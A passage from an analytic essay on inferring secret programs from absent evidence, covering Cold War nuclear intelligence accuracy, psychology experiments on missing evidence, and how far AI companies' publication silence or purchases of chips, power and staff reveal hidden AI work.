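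The officials still believed that the reactor was for weapons, because they could think of no other use for it. By "low confidence" they meant that they had little direct evidence, not that they thought the conclusion improbable. This understandably confused several reporters at the briefing. Saying "probably, about 80 percent, but mostly by elimination" would have conveyed both points.

After the strike, Syria demolished the ruins, buried them and put up a new building on top. The White House (2008) said that this reinforced its confidence that the reactor was not for peaceful purposes. The intelligence officials thought it pointed the same way, if anything, but still had only low confidence that Syria had a weapons program. They were right to be cautious, because a government that had secretly built a reactor of any kind would want to hide the remains from inspectors. The burial was therefore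 good evidence of a secret reactor but weaker evidence of what the reactor was for. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building had very likely been a nuclear reactor.

### Experiments on missing evidence

Psychologists have tested how well people notice and use what is absent. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) used a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches, to ask people why a car might fail to start. The branches included the battery, the fuel system and vandalism, and the last was "all other problems". Participants estimated how many out of 100 failures belonged to each branch.

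People who saw the full tree put about 8 failures in the last branch, "all other problems". Another group saw the tree without three branches to which the first group had assigned 39 failures. Those failures were still just as common, so the second group should have put about 47 under "all other problems". They put 14 there and spread the rest over the other branches they could see. Experienced mechanics doing the same task moved only about half as many failures to the last branch as they should have. An analyst whose list of explanations omits "rockets" may likewise put too much weight on "centrifuges" without noticing the omission.

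Listing the absent evidence does not entirely solve the problem. In *Missing the dog that failed to bark in the nighttime*, Cherubini, Rusconi and colleagues (2013) gave 126 students 18 problems about two decks of 100 cards each. The students knew how many cards in each deck carried each letter. They learned which letters a card did and did not carry, and had to say which deck it had probably come from.

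In every problem, the letters on the card favoured one deck and the missing letters favoured the other. Suppose each deck has 100 cards. B is on 80 cards in deck 1 and 40 in deck 2, while C is on 90 cards in deck 1 and 50 in deck 2. A card has B but not C. Having B makes deck 1 twice as likely, but lacking C makes deck 2 five times as likely, because 50 cards in deck 2 lack C, compared with 10 in deck 1. Together, the two clues favour deck 2 by 5 to 2. The students mostly based their answers on the letters that were present, a tendency psychologists call the feature-positive effect. The tendency persisted when the test gave the number of cards *without* each letter. Students who relied on the present letters most often also tended to be more confident.

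Other results are more encouraging. *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* reports two experiments in which people had to decide whether something had not happened yet or never would. The researchers varied how surprising the absence was. Participants' answers broadly followed Bayes' rule, and they drew stronger conclusions from an absence that was less likely to be a coincidence. Cherubini and colleagues also describe a 1981 study of physicians in a real clinic, which found no significant tendency to undervalue absent symptoms. Its authors warned that the physicians might have been responding to symptoms that were present whenever others were absent.

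None of these experiments tested intelligence analysts. The mechanics are the closest comparison, and their results suggest that expertise reduces the fault-tree error without removing it. But an intelligence analyst's task is harder than the card players' because she has to estimate the probabilities, which they knew, and because someone may be hiding evidence from her.

The experiments also fit one half of the Iraq failure better than the other. The Army center's analysts never compared the tubes with the Nasser rocket. This omission resembles the fault-tree error, and a fuller list of explanations might have prompted them to make the comparison. The analysts who found no sign of a centrifuge plant knew that evidence was missing, but they already had an explanation for its absence. A longer list would not have helped them unless they had decided in advance how many failed searches would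 lead them to reject that explanation.

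## How often intelligence services have judged secret programs correctly

Commissions and journalists investigated the American errors over Iraq at length, but correct estimates do not prompt inquiries. To learn how often analysts are right, several political scientists have collected old estimates and checked them against what historians now know.

### Three very different scores

Alexander Bollfrass spent several years comparing how American, British, and West and East German intelligence tracked nuclear programs during the Cold War. In an article for Good Authority, he reports that British and American estimates were correct well over 90 percent of the time, while continental European services were wrong half the time. The false alarm over Iraq was an unusual kind of mistake, because underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s.

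Miller (2021) gives the Americans a somewhat lower score in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*. He examined close to 200 of their judgments, made between 1957 and 1966, about which countries intended to get nuclear weapons, and found that nearly 80 percent were correct.

In *Misunderestimation*, Montgomery and Mount (2006) studied 16 of the 25 states that may have tried to develop nuclear weapons. They found that the United States had overestimated programs far more often than it had underestimated them or judged them correctly. According to Koch in *Weapons grade*, by 2010 Montgomery counted nine overestimates among the 16, including Libya, North Korea and Iran.

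### What counts as correct

Bollfrass's article for Good Authority does not define what counts as a correct estimate. He explains his approach in *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* (2021), a narrower study of India and Argentina that gives no overall percentage. He includes an assessment only if it fully evaluates how close a country was to nuclear weapons and an intelligence service or other government body issued it in its own name to its country's leaders. This excludes most day-to-day reporting. He judges each assessment individually by comparing it with later histories of the program.

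Judgments about secret programs can be hard to classify as right or wrong. In 1969 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee predicted that India would not develop a nuclear capability in the next five years. India tested its first device five years and four months later, so the prediction was literally correct, but a minister who had relied on it would have felt poorly served.

Argentina poses a more serious problem for judging how well intelligence services find hidden plants. In 1978 it began to build a secret uranium enrichment plant near Pilcaniyeu, and only about a dozen people in the country knew about the whole project. British assessments from 1979 and 1980 said that Argentina had no weapons program but wanted to keep the option. Bollfrass considers them accurate about Argentina's intentions, although the analysts did not know the plant existed. Argentina's president announced it in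 1983. In 1985 the CIA claimed to have known about the plant since 1981, but its earlier assessments had not mentioned it. A former Argentine official recalled that an American attaché had asked to inspect the site because of satellite images, but his hosts had camouflaged everything and he learned nothing.

Miller uses a more mechanical rule, which counts a judgment as correct if it gave an event more than a 50 percent chance and the event happened within the stated time, or less than 50 percent and it did not. The online appendix to *Learning to Predict Proliferation* shows that he left out 54 judgments, about a fifth of the total, because words like "could" or "might" made them impossible to score. An agency could therefore improve its score by being vague whenever it was unsure. Miller checked for this and found that vague judgments did not become more common as accuracy improved.

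Easy cases can also raise the score. Suppose a service judges 100 countries, six of which have secret programs. If it always answers "no program", it is right 94 percent of the time but misses all six programs. In Miller's data, every judgment was correct for 19 countries, including Albania, Denmark and Hungary, which were judged only once each. The Americans were right in only two of four judgments about France and one of three about South Africa.

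It is therefore more useful to separate the two kinds of prediction.

| American judgment | Correct in 1957–58 | Correct in 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| The country will pursue or acquire weapons | 44% of 32 | 84% of 51 |
| It will not | 64% of 11 | 88% of 105 |

The improvement in the top row can't come from easy negatives, but many of these judgments repeat earlier ones. West Germany and Japan account for 20 judgments each, and an analyst who understood West German politics in 1960 would probably have been right again in 1961 and 1963.

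The judgments that the agencies presented as certain also became more accurate. In 1957 and 1958, only six of 14 were right. From 1960 to 1966, 29 of 31 such judgments were right. Individual officials seem to do much worse without the review that a finished estimate receives. In a survey of about 2,000 national security officials, *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) found that statements they considered 90 percent likely were true only 58 percent of the time.

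### Why the studies disagree

Montgomery and Mount's sample contains only countries that may have sought the bomb, so it leaves out the easy cases of countries that clearly did not. They also score countries, whereas Bollfrass scores individual estimates. If an agency wrote 20 good estimates of one country's program and then one that badly exaggerated it, 95 percent of its estimates would be good, but a study that gives each country a single mark might record an overestimate.

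The results also depend on the period studied. The false alarms in Miller's data are concentrated in the late 1950s, when the agencies repeatedly expected countries such as Belgium, Canada, Italy and Sweden to seek nuclear weapons. Bollfrass's data, which show ten underestimates for every overestimate, start after that.

Judgments about whether an intelligence claim was correct can also change as new evidence appears. Koch reports that in 2010 Montgomery thought the American claims about a North Korean centrifuge program looked dubious. That November, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall that it said contained 2,000 centrifuges. North Korea might have built the hall well after the Americans first made the claims, but the claims no longer looked clearly exaggerated.

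Montgomery mainly blames policy for the errors, and notes that warnings about North Korea became more ominous as its relations with Washington worsened. Bollfrass puts more weight on the programs' own features. Both find that judging intentions is a weak point. Montgomery wants analysts to learn more about other countries' internal politics. Bollfrass finds that analysts usually described India's and Argentina's existing capabilities well but had much more trouble predicting what either government would do with them.

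### Five programs and what revealed them

Neither kind of score shows which evidence exposed a program. The five cases below give some idea of how much silences and indirect traces have contributed to analysts' judgments, but they are not a fair sample, because they are famous partly for the serious mistakes analysts made.

| Program | Began | Recognised | What revealed it | Main error | Role of silences and indirect traces |
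|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic bomb | 1942; crash program from 1945 | 1945–46 | Letters, informants and calcium orders; air samples for the 1949 test | Test expected around 1953 | Large, through the calcium orders |
| Chinese atomic bomb | 1955 | By 1962 | Mainly photographs from above | Wrong bomb material, and a test expected too late | Small |
| Israel's Dimona reactor | About 1955 | Late 1960 | Aerial photographs and reports from visitors and diplomats | Recognised about five years late | Small |
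| Indian nuclear explosive | 1964; restarted 1972 | Possibility from 1961 | The test itself, in May 1974 | No warning of the test | None |
| Soviet biological weapons | 1920s | Suspected for decades; full scale from 1989 | A defector | Judged limited in 1965, before a great expansion | Some, through an anthrax outbreak in 1979 |

Analysts did not discover any of these programs by noticing a silence. In the biological case they had a good clue of this kind, the missing mentions of Vozrozhdeniya Island, but made little use of it. Purchases were important only in the Soviet atomic case, where the clue was calcium from Bitterfeld.

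The analysts who had the calcium evidence got the date wrong, but people without such evidence were further off. War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives* reports that Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, expected the Soviets to need 20 years to build an atomic bomb, and that President Truman thought they never would.

Historians disagree about why American atomic intelligence did so much better on Germany during the war than it did after the war. *Book Review Roundtable*, a discussion of Vince Houghton's *The Nuclear Spies*, describes his argument that centralised control made the wartime assessments more accurate. Two reviewers, Rovner and Gallagher, think it mattered more that scientists outside government found it harder to take part after the war. Physical access must have mattered too, since Allied investigators could enter German laboratories in 1945.

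According to the Jewish Policy Center's *America's Nuclear Nightmares*, photographs showed the CIA in August 1964 that Lop Nor in China was definitely a nuclear test site and would be ready in about two months. But the CIA assumed that the bomb material would come from a small plutonium reactor at Baotou, which could not produce enough before mid-1965, and speculated that the Soviets might have supplied the rest. China tested a bomb in October, using uranium it had enriched itself at Lanzhou. The nearly finished test site should have made the CIA more doubtful of its plutonium assumption, because a government is unlikely to prepare a site so long before it has anything to test there.

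American intelligence failed to recognise what Israel, a friendly country, was building at Dimona, even though the project was large. The Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery* quotes the historians Avner Cohen and William Burr, who point out that the Americans understood what it was only in the last months of 1960. Israel had made its secret deal with France more than three years earlier and had been digging at the site for at least two years. An American post-mortem in January 1961 recommended collecting more intelligence, sharing it better and paying closer attention to governments' motives.

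Other services did worse. As late as 1985, West German intelligence told a minister that it had no proof that Israel had operational nuclear weapons. East Germany's Stasi got its best information on the subject from contacts in the West German government, so agreement between the two services would have added little evidence. In 1988 East German military intelligence announced that Israel had exactly 20 warheads. Nobody can check that estimate, because Israel has never said how many it has.

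Better intelligence might not have changed the outcome in Israel or Pakistan. The CIA's *Improving Role of Intel* argues that American policymakers had adequate intelligence about both countries but put other priorities first. This argument is more convincing for later years than for the late 1950s, when the US government did not yet understand what Dimona was.

The Americans came close to predicting India's nuclear test. In August 1972 they gave roughly even odds that India would test a device within several years and call it peaceful, as it did in May 1974. By then they were paying less attention. Their post-mortem found that analysts had barely looked at the few reports that hinted at India's intentions, and that each group of collectors had assumed somebody else was responsible for finding hard evidence.

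British and American analysts also assumed that India would not make an explosive with plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful use. India had said openly that it did not think a peaceful underground explosion would break its agreements. British analysts had considered that India might evade the safeguards on the Canadian reactors, but they deleted this judgment before sending their assessment to their allies. After India's test, the Americans overcorrected and thought it more likely than not that India would build nuclear weapons, possibly at once, but India did not decide on an arsenal until 1989.

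### Why import-heavy programs are hard to judge

Bollfrass found that intelligence services were less accurate in judging programs that relied heavily on imports. He calls this counterintuitive, since foreign orders should be easier to track than work inside a closed country. For example, British and American intelligence watched A. Q. Khan's purchases for Pakistan but still underestimated the country's progress.

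One likely reason is that a purchase doesn't show whether a country's engineers can make the equipment work. Montgomery argues that parts supplied in secret are often very poor, and that Libya and Iraq failed despite a great deal of foreign help. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer who studied 21 centrifuge programs, told MIT News' *3 Questions* that their own political and bureaucratic institutions seem to have held back Libya and possibly Iraq. Pakistan bought similar equipment and succeeded. An analyst who judged programs by their purchases could have overestimated Libya's and underestimated Pakistan's.

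Imports can also let a country skip years of development and progress faster than analysts expect. Analysts see only the import orders that somebody notices or reports, and in Iraq those orders drew attention away from the calutrons.

Imports may not be the only cause, however. *The Half-Lives of Others*, a summary of Bollfrass's wider research, reports that programs without international safeguards were also harder to assess. Countries that buy secretly abroad often keep inspectors out too, and there are too few programs to separate the two effects with much confidence.

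Open trade seems to have helped West Germany's intelligence service understand Argentina's nuclear capabilities. West Germany had sold Argentina its first power reactor, and the service understood those capabilities well despite having fewer means of collection than the Americans. But its 1985 assessment omitted the enrichment plant that Argentina had announced two years earlier.

### Small plants and programs nobody has found

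A future program might not need suspicious imports. Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly any state could build basic 1960s-style centrifuges without foreign help or controlled materials, and that a secret program using them would be extremely hard to find. Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, cites Kemp's article for an estimate that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could spend perhaps $20 million to build a plant big enough for one bomb a year.

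Such a plant would need about 1,000 of the more advanced Pakistani P-2 centrifuges and 500 square metres of floor space, according to *Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant*. That is slightly larger than a basketball court. The plant would draw about 200 kilowatts. Finding one would not prove that a country was building a bomb. Kemp notes that most countries with centrifuge technology, including Italy and Sweden, did not build nuclear weapons.

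Bollfrass found that services judged large, complex programs less accurately than small ones, which seems to conflict with Kemp's warning. But analysts have more to get wrong about a large program once they know it exists, and researchers can't count errors about small programs that were never found.

Undiscovered programs are missing from every table of cases, and wrong judgments about them can be scored as correct. Suppose an agency judged in 1975 that a country had no weapons program, when it actually had a small one and later closed it and destroyed the records. A researcher today would mark the agency's judgment correct. Intelligence services therefore look better at finding programs than they are, by an amount nobody knows.

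Secrecy can also hide successes. The United States has not released documents that might settle whether it knew about Argentina's plant, and British censors have blacked out several titles in a register of nuclear assessments. A service that discovered a program through a spy still in place would have good reason to keep the discovery secret.

Researchers could try to estimate how many secret programs remain unknown the way biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake, by comparing two separate catches. Suppose intelligence services had detected 12 programs, governments had later confessed to ten, and six were on both lists. The services would then have found six of the ten confessed programs, or 60 percent. If they found the same share of all programs, the total would be 12 ÷ 0.6, or 20. The two lists contain 16 different programs, so four would still be unknown.

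The calculation assumes that foreign detection of a program doesn't make a government more likely to confess to it. But detection often leads to inspections and pressure that produce a confession. This would make the two lists overlap more than the calculation assumes, so the true number of undiscovered programs would probably be higher than four.

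## What silence from an AI company would show

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell their AI models, so an analyst doesn't have to infer that they are building them. She might still want to know whether one of these frontier AI developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose models of their time) has made an advance it is keeping secret. She probably couldn't infer that from the company's silence, because such companies now keep quiet about most of their work.

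### What the companies stopped publishing

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, design and sources of training text. The company's March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the size, architecture, data, training method and computing power, citing competition and safety. Early in 2024, Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* described a wider change. For a decade technology companies had attracted academics partly by promising that they could go on publishing, but the leading AI firms were now asking staff to keep their results secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers.

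Google DeepMind also tightened its rules on publishing research, the Financial Times reported in April 2025. The report relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reports that "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind blocked some papers altogether, including comparisons that made its Gemini models look bad.

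An embargo can look like a much bigger change than it is. Suppose a laboratory finishes one paper a month on a topic and begins a six-month embargo in January. Nothing appears until July, so the year's total falls from 12 to six, even though the work continues and every paper will eventually appear. The total returns to 12 the following year.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scores developers out of 100, is the closest thing to a yearly measure of disclosure. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to just under 41 in 2025. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, how people use their models, and the effects of that use.

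Part of that fall comes from changes in the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) made several indicators stricter and scored some companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney, which got 14 points each. But OpenAI lost 14 points, Meta 29 and Mistral 37, and some companies withheld facts they had once disclosed. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

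Counts of AI companies' papers show that there are few, but they don't show a decline. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026) describes a study in which John Ioannidis of Stanford and his colleagues searched for papers from 317 private AI companies worth more than $1 billion. More than half had never produced a paper or preprint with one of their own researchers as first or corresponding author. Only eight of OpenAI's about 4,500 employees had published five or more such papers. The companies accounted for one in every 1,000 AI papers published in 2025, according to the Science article that Roughly Daily quotes. The study left out blog posts and technical reports, where AI companies now publish much of their research. There seems to be no comparable count for 2026.

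Outside evaluators can fill only some of these gaps. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators may publish, because they feared for their trade secrets.

### Methods, models and lines of research

A company can be silent about how it trains its models, about the existence of a particular model, or about a whole line of research. These silences have different baselines and different innocent explanations.

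| Silence about | Baseline | Innocent explanations | What would be unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Normal at most leading developers | Rivals would copy them; publishers might sue over training data; details might help people misuse the model | A company that usually explains its methods stops |
| A model's existence | Normal for weeks or months before release | The model is unfinished or failed safety tests; lawyers are limiting statements before a share offering | A much longer gap than usual, while rivals keep releasing models |
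| A line of research | Varies by company and topic | The work failed; the team left; the topic became a product; papers are under embargo | Several companies stop at once, while neighbouring topics continue |

Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion, as Wan and colleagues note, so a company may have good legal reason not to list the books it trained on. Staff turnover can also cause silence, because so few employees publish regularly. If one small team leaves to start a company, its old employer may never publish on the subject again.

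A share offering can explain either silence or publicity, because lawyers usually want a company to say less beforehand, but investors like impressive results. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) suggests that OpenAI's mathematical results could help its planned stock market launch.

### Working the number

Suppose an analyst gives a company a 10 percent chance of having made a breakthrough, such as a far cheaper way to train models. She thinks the company would be silent about its methods 95 percent of the time if it had made the breakthrough and 85 percent of the time if it had not. The likelihood ratio is 95/85, or about 1.12, so silence raises her estimate to only about 11 percent. Among 1,000 such companies, 860 would be silent, and 95 of those would have made the breakthrough.

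If the company published its methods, the ratio would be 5/15 and her estimate would fall below 4 percent. She would therefore learn more from publication than from silence, but she should expect publication only 14 percent of the time.

The 10 percent has to refer to a specific breakthrough, because the company usually has some unreleased model better than its public ones. Developers test a model before they sell it. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that, according to her sources, both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. It is harder to determine how much better those models are, and we can't infer it from silence about methods.

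OpenAI has since published figures that offer a rough check on this. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) disclosed how well the company's models predict the next piece of text once pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, is complete. He acknowledged that this would help competitors, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* says developers usually guard such figures closely and that none were available from other laboratories.

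Lower scores are better on this measure. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the scores then barely improved for almost three years, until GPT-5.2, and improved greatly with the models that followed. OpenAI kept most of its training methods secret throughout. It was about as silent when pretraining was stalled as when it was advancing quickly, so outsiders could not have used its silence to tell whether pretraining was progressing.

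This is only one company, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI also made large gains during the stalled years by training models to reason.

Readers are already guessing at what other companies withhold. Mowshowitz quotes Nathan Calvin, who strongly suspects that the unredacted version of METR's report on Anthropic contains similar scores. Calvin has no inside information, but thinks METR, which tests AI models, would naturally have looked at them. His suspicion is reasonable, though a redaction shows only that the report contained something sensitive.

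### When several companies stop at once

Silence would be more informative if several companies dropped the same topic together. Suppose five companies regularly publish on how a model can keep learning after its release. Within six months, three of them stop, but all five keep publishing on related topics, such as how to run models more cheaply. A general ban on papers could not explain that pattern.

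If each company has a 10 percent chance of dropping the topic in a given six months, and they decide independently, the chance that at least three drop it is about 0.9 percent. But they may all be responding to the same disappointing result, lawsuit or safety concern. If such a shared cause has a 4 percent chance of stopping the papers, the total chance that at least three companies drop the topic without a breakthrough is about 4.8 percent.

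Suppose also that a breakthrough on the topic would lead at least three companies to stop 40 percent of the time. That figure is generous, because the other companies would have to hear about the breakthrough or make it themselves. The likelihood ratio is then about 8, which raises a 10 percent probability to 48 percent. If the analyst forgot about shared causes, she would get 84 percent.

The starting probability of 10 percent is also too high if she noticed this topic only because she was watching a hundred topics. If she starts from 1 percent, the same evidence raises the probability to about 8 percent.

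She can test the shared causes by looking outside the companies. If universities are also publishing fewer papers on the subject, it was probably a dead end. If the companies soon start selling models that learn after release, they may have stopped publishing to protect those products. There seems to be no well-documented case of AI companies jointly dropping a topic because of a hidden breakthrough, so the 40 percent is a guess.

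### How long companies hold models back

A company sometimes announces what a model has done before releasing it, and the time between the announcement and the release is the minimum time the company held the model back. Willison (2026) noted on 1 August that OpenAI had published mathematical results from an internal version of Astra, its next major model. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported Astra's release in early September, at least a month later. In October OpenAI published results from another internal model, which was still unreleased seven weeks later, when Mills wrote her article.

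The full delays must be longer, because OpenAI had the models before it announced their results. No systematic study of such delays seems to exist. But if a month or two is an ordinary minimum, an analyst should infer nothing from a similar silence about a company's next model. She would have more reason to investigate if a company that normally released a model every three months released none for a year, while its rivals kept releasing models at their usual pace.

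Even a year's silence would be ambiguous. The company might have had a failed training run, too few chips, or a model it considers unsafe to sell. Mills reports that people inside and outside Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Under that policy, a company with an extraordinary model and a company whose latest model had failed could look the same from outside.

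### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not named or released. The manuscripts were grouped into 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. It did not publish the prompts. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. About 42 percent of the main results had formal versions that a computer could check.

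Outsiders had plenty of warning that something like this was possible, but none of it came from silence. In July 2025 an unreleased OpenAI model solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* notes that prediction markets had given an AI less than a 20 percent chance of winning gold that year, under slightly stricter rules. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes how the company tried an internal model on ten research-level problems that February.

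The results then became more impressive. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* notes that an unreleased model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős in May, and presents results on ten more problems that had gone at least a decade without progress. In September OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and then said an internal model had resolved more than 100 open problems.

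On 5 October an outsider could therefore have inferred that OpenAI had an unreleased model that could do research mathematics and might soon publish more than 100 results. She could not have known which problems the model had solved or whether the proofs were correct. She also could not have estimated its success rate, because OpenAI had not said how many problems the model had failed to solve, as Willison pointed out in August. The company gave the figure of 4,000 only in October.

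She could have inferred little from OpenAI's weeks of silence about which problems it had solved. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the company was consulting a panel of mathematicians about how to release the results. But a company that had exaggerated its September claim might also have delayed publishing details.

A test for missing papers would have failed here, because OpenAI was announcing more mathematics than before. A company has good reason to advertise a proof, because doing so impresses customers and investors without helping rivals build the model. Silence about results can therefore be evidence against a breakthrough. If 50 percent of companies with a breakthrough in mathematics would stay silent about their results, compared with 85 percent of companies without one, silence lowers the probability of a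 breakthrough from 10 percent to about 6 percent.

### How this differs from 1942

Flerov's inference from the missing fission papers depended on conditions that no longer hold for AI companies.

| | American fission research, 1940–42 | Frontier AI, 2023–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Who publishes | Mostly university physicists, who build careers on papers | Company employees, whose employer may prefer secrecy |
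| Commercial reason for silence | Slight | Strong |
| How fast others can copy a result | Years, with large industrial plants | Sometimes months |
| Where results appear | A few journals | Preprints, company blogs, code repositories and social media |
| Who withholds them | One committee, for the whole subject | Each company separately |

The largest difference between the silence of an AI company and that of American physicists in 1940 is commercial. The physicists had few ordinary reasons to stop publishing on the most exciting subject in their field, whereas an AI company can lose money by publishing. Xu quotes the AI ethicist Mohamed Abdalla, who calls Google's 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, a cautionary tale. Google patented parts of the technology, but nobody pays Google for them.

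Rapid copying also leaves an analyst less time to notice a silence. German physicists never obtained Fermi's figure for carbon, so the secret remained valuable for years. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model in September 2024 without explaining how it was trained, and four months later DeepSeek released R1 and described its own method. An analyst comparing annual counts of papers might have noticed OpenAI's silence only after DeepSeek had published a way to train such a model.

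Preprints and blogs appear much faster than journals did, but they make it harder to show that something is missing. Flerov could look through the main American physics journals in one library. OpenAI released its manuscripts in a code repository, so an analyst who counted only journal articles would have missed its largest mathematical publication. Before she concludes that researchers have stopped publishing on a topic, she has to check whether they have started publishing somewhere else.

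Employees also have more ways to speak out when a company is silent. Mills had more than two dozen sources for her account of the unreleased models. The sources were anonymous, and any who were alarmed by the models may have overstated their abilities. But they could describe how the models behaved in tests, which counting missing papers would not have shown.

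## Looking for a hidden AI project through people, purchases and computing power

A company that keeps quiet about its models still has customers and a public address. A covert AI project is one whose existence a government or company hides from rivals or inspectors, so outsiders may not know to ask about it. But the project still has to get researchers, chips and electricity from somewhere.

A government that starts from nothing has to recruit people and buy or rent equipment, while a company that already trains large models can reassign some of its own people and equipment.

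| Trace | Government project | Secret work inside an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| People | Researchers leave known jobs | Researchers keep the same employer |
| Chips | New orders, perhaps through intermediaries | The company already owns them |
| Power and cooling | A new supply, or an old factory's | Little visible change |
| Rented computing | Payments under other names | An ordinary business expense |
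| Who could reveal it | Suppliers, former colleagues and staff | Mostly staff |

An outsider therefore has little chance of spotting secret work inside a company. She could compare the number of chips the company has bought with the number its customers seem to use, but ordinary research also needs chips, so a gap would prove little. Purchases and staff movements are mainly useful for finding government projects.

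### From eight chips to half a million

Even a government project could begin very small. Scher judges that AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programs, because only its chips and data centres have a notable physical footprint, and research needs relatively few chips. He cites Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), which found that about half of the technical innovations it examined from two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to develop.

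If one H100-equivalent uses about a kilowatt, including cooling, eight of them draw as much power as three or four electric kettles. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size in the world.

However, developers report that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones, and some of the most important innovations bring different benefits at different scales. A project therefore has to test ideas on far more chips to find out which are worth using, and training a leading model may take more still. A cluster of 500,000 H100-equivalents, at a kilowatt each, would draw 500 megawatts. Nearly all of that power would become heat, twice as much as a reactor making plutonium for ten bombs a year produces. Newer chips need less power for the same work, but a cluster of that size would still be hard to hide.

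An analyst who finds no large data centre can lower her estimate of how likely it is that a country is secretly training a leading model, but she has learned almost nothing about whether it is secretly looking for better methods.

Scher's catalogue lists 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on frontier AI research. Twenty of them involve organisations that have declared themselves, chips that inspectors already monitor, or efforts to stop dangerous knowledge from spreading. Only eight are for covert projects:

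- whistleblowers
- intelligence gathering on known suspects
- intelligence gathering to find unknown ones
- interviews
- search warrants
- lie detection
- sting operations
- public orders from leaders to comply

Most of these methods depend on getting somebody to talk. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to work best. He suggests the US Securities and Exchange Commission as a model. It pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

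### Researchers who move

Scher's estimates of how many people have relevant skills range from thousands, counting only technical staff at the leading companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer. He thinks tens of thousands is reasonable. Suppose there are 20,000, and 15 percent of them change jobs each year. If a covert project hires 200, their departures will be mixed in with 3,000 ordinary ones.

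A cluster of departures is easier to notice in a small specialty, in AI as in other sciences. Perhaps only a few hundred people in a country have managed a training run on tens of thousands of chips. If 20 of them leave their jobs within a few months and none has a known employer a year later, an analyst should investigate. But they may have founded a company and not yet announced it, which is common in this industry.

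Travel limits make Chinese researchers harder to follow. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. DeepSeek was publishing its models at the time, so such limits don't imply a secret project. Beijing has other reasons to keep its specialists at home. It later blocked an American buyer from acquiring Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore. Williams quotes a consultant in Shanghai who took this to mean that Chinese AI talent was "not for sale" to American companies.

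The travel limits also make a researcher's absence from a conference less useful as evidence. Suppose 40 percent of Chinese researchers with papers at an American conference normally stay away, compared with 95 percent of those who have joined a secret project. An absence then has a likelihood ratio of about 2.4. If travel limits keep 90 percent of all Chinese researchers away, the ratio falls to less than 1.1, and an absence is almost no evidence of secret work.

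People from AI companies often take government roles publicly. In June 2025 the US Army publicly swore in executives from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir as reserve officers, and Britain's AI Security Institute has openly recruited from leading developers to test their models. It would be more suspicious if several people who know how to train large models took government jobs with vague titles and did no visible testing or advisory work.

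If frontier research were banned, anyone still hiring people to train large models would stand out much more than today, when dozens of companies compete for them. Scher guesses that a ban would cut total research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level.

### Orders for chips and electricity

High-Flyer, a Chinese finance firm that used computer models to trade shares, made the kind of odd purchase that analysts look for. It went from a single AI chip to 1,000 by 2019 and invested roughly $180 million in two data centres. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, only four other companies in China had that many chips, all of them big technology companies. In 2023 High-Flyer's founder, Liang Wenfeng, started DeepSeek.

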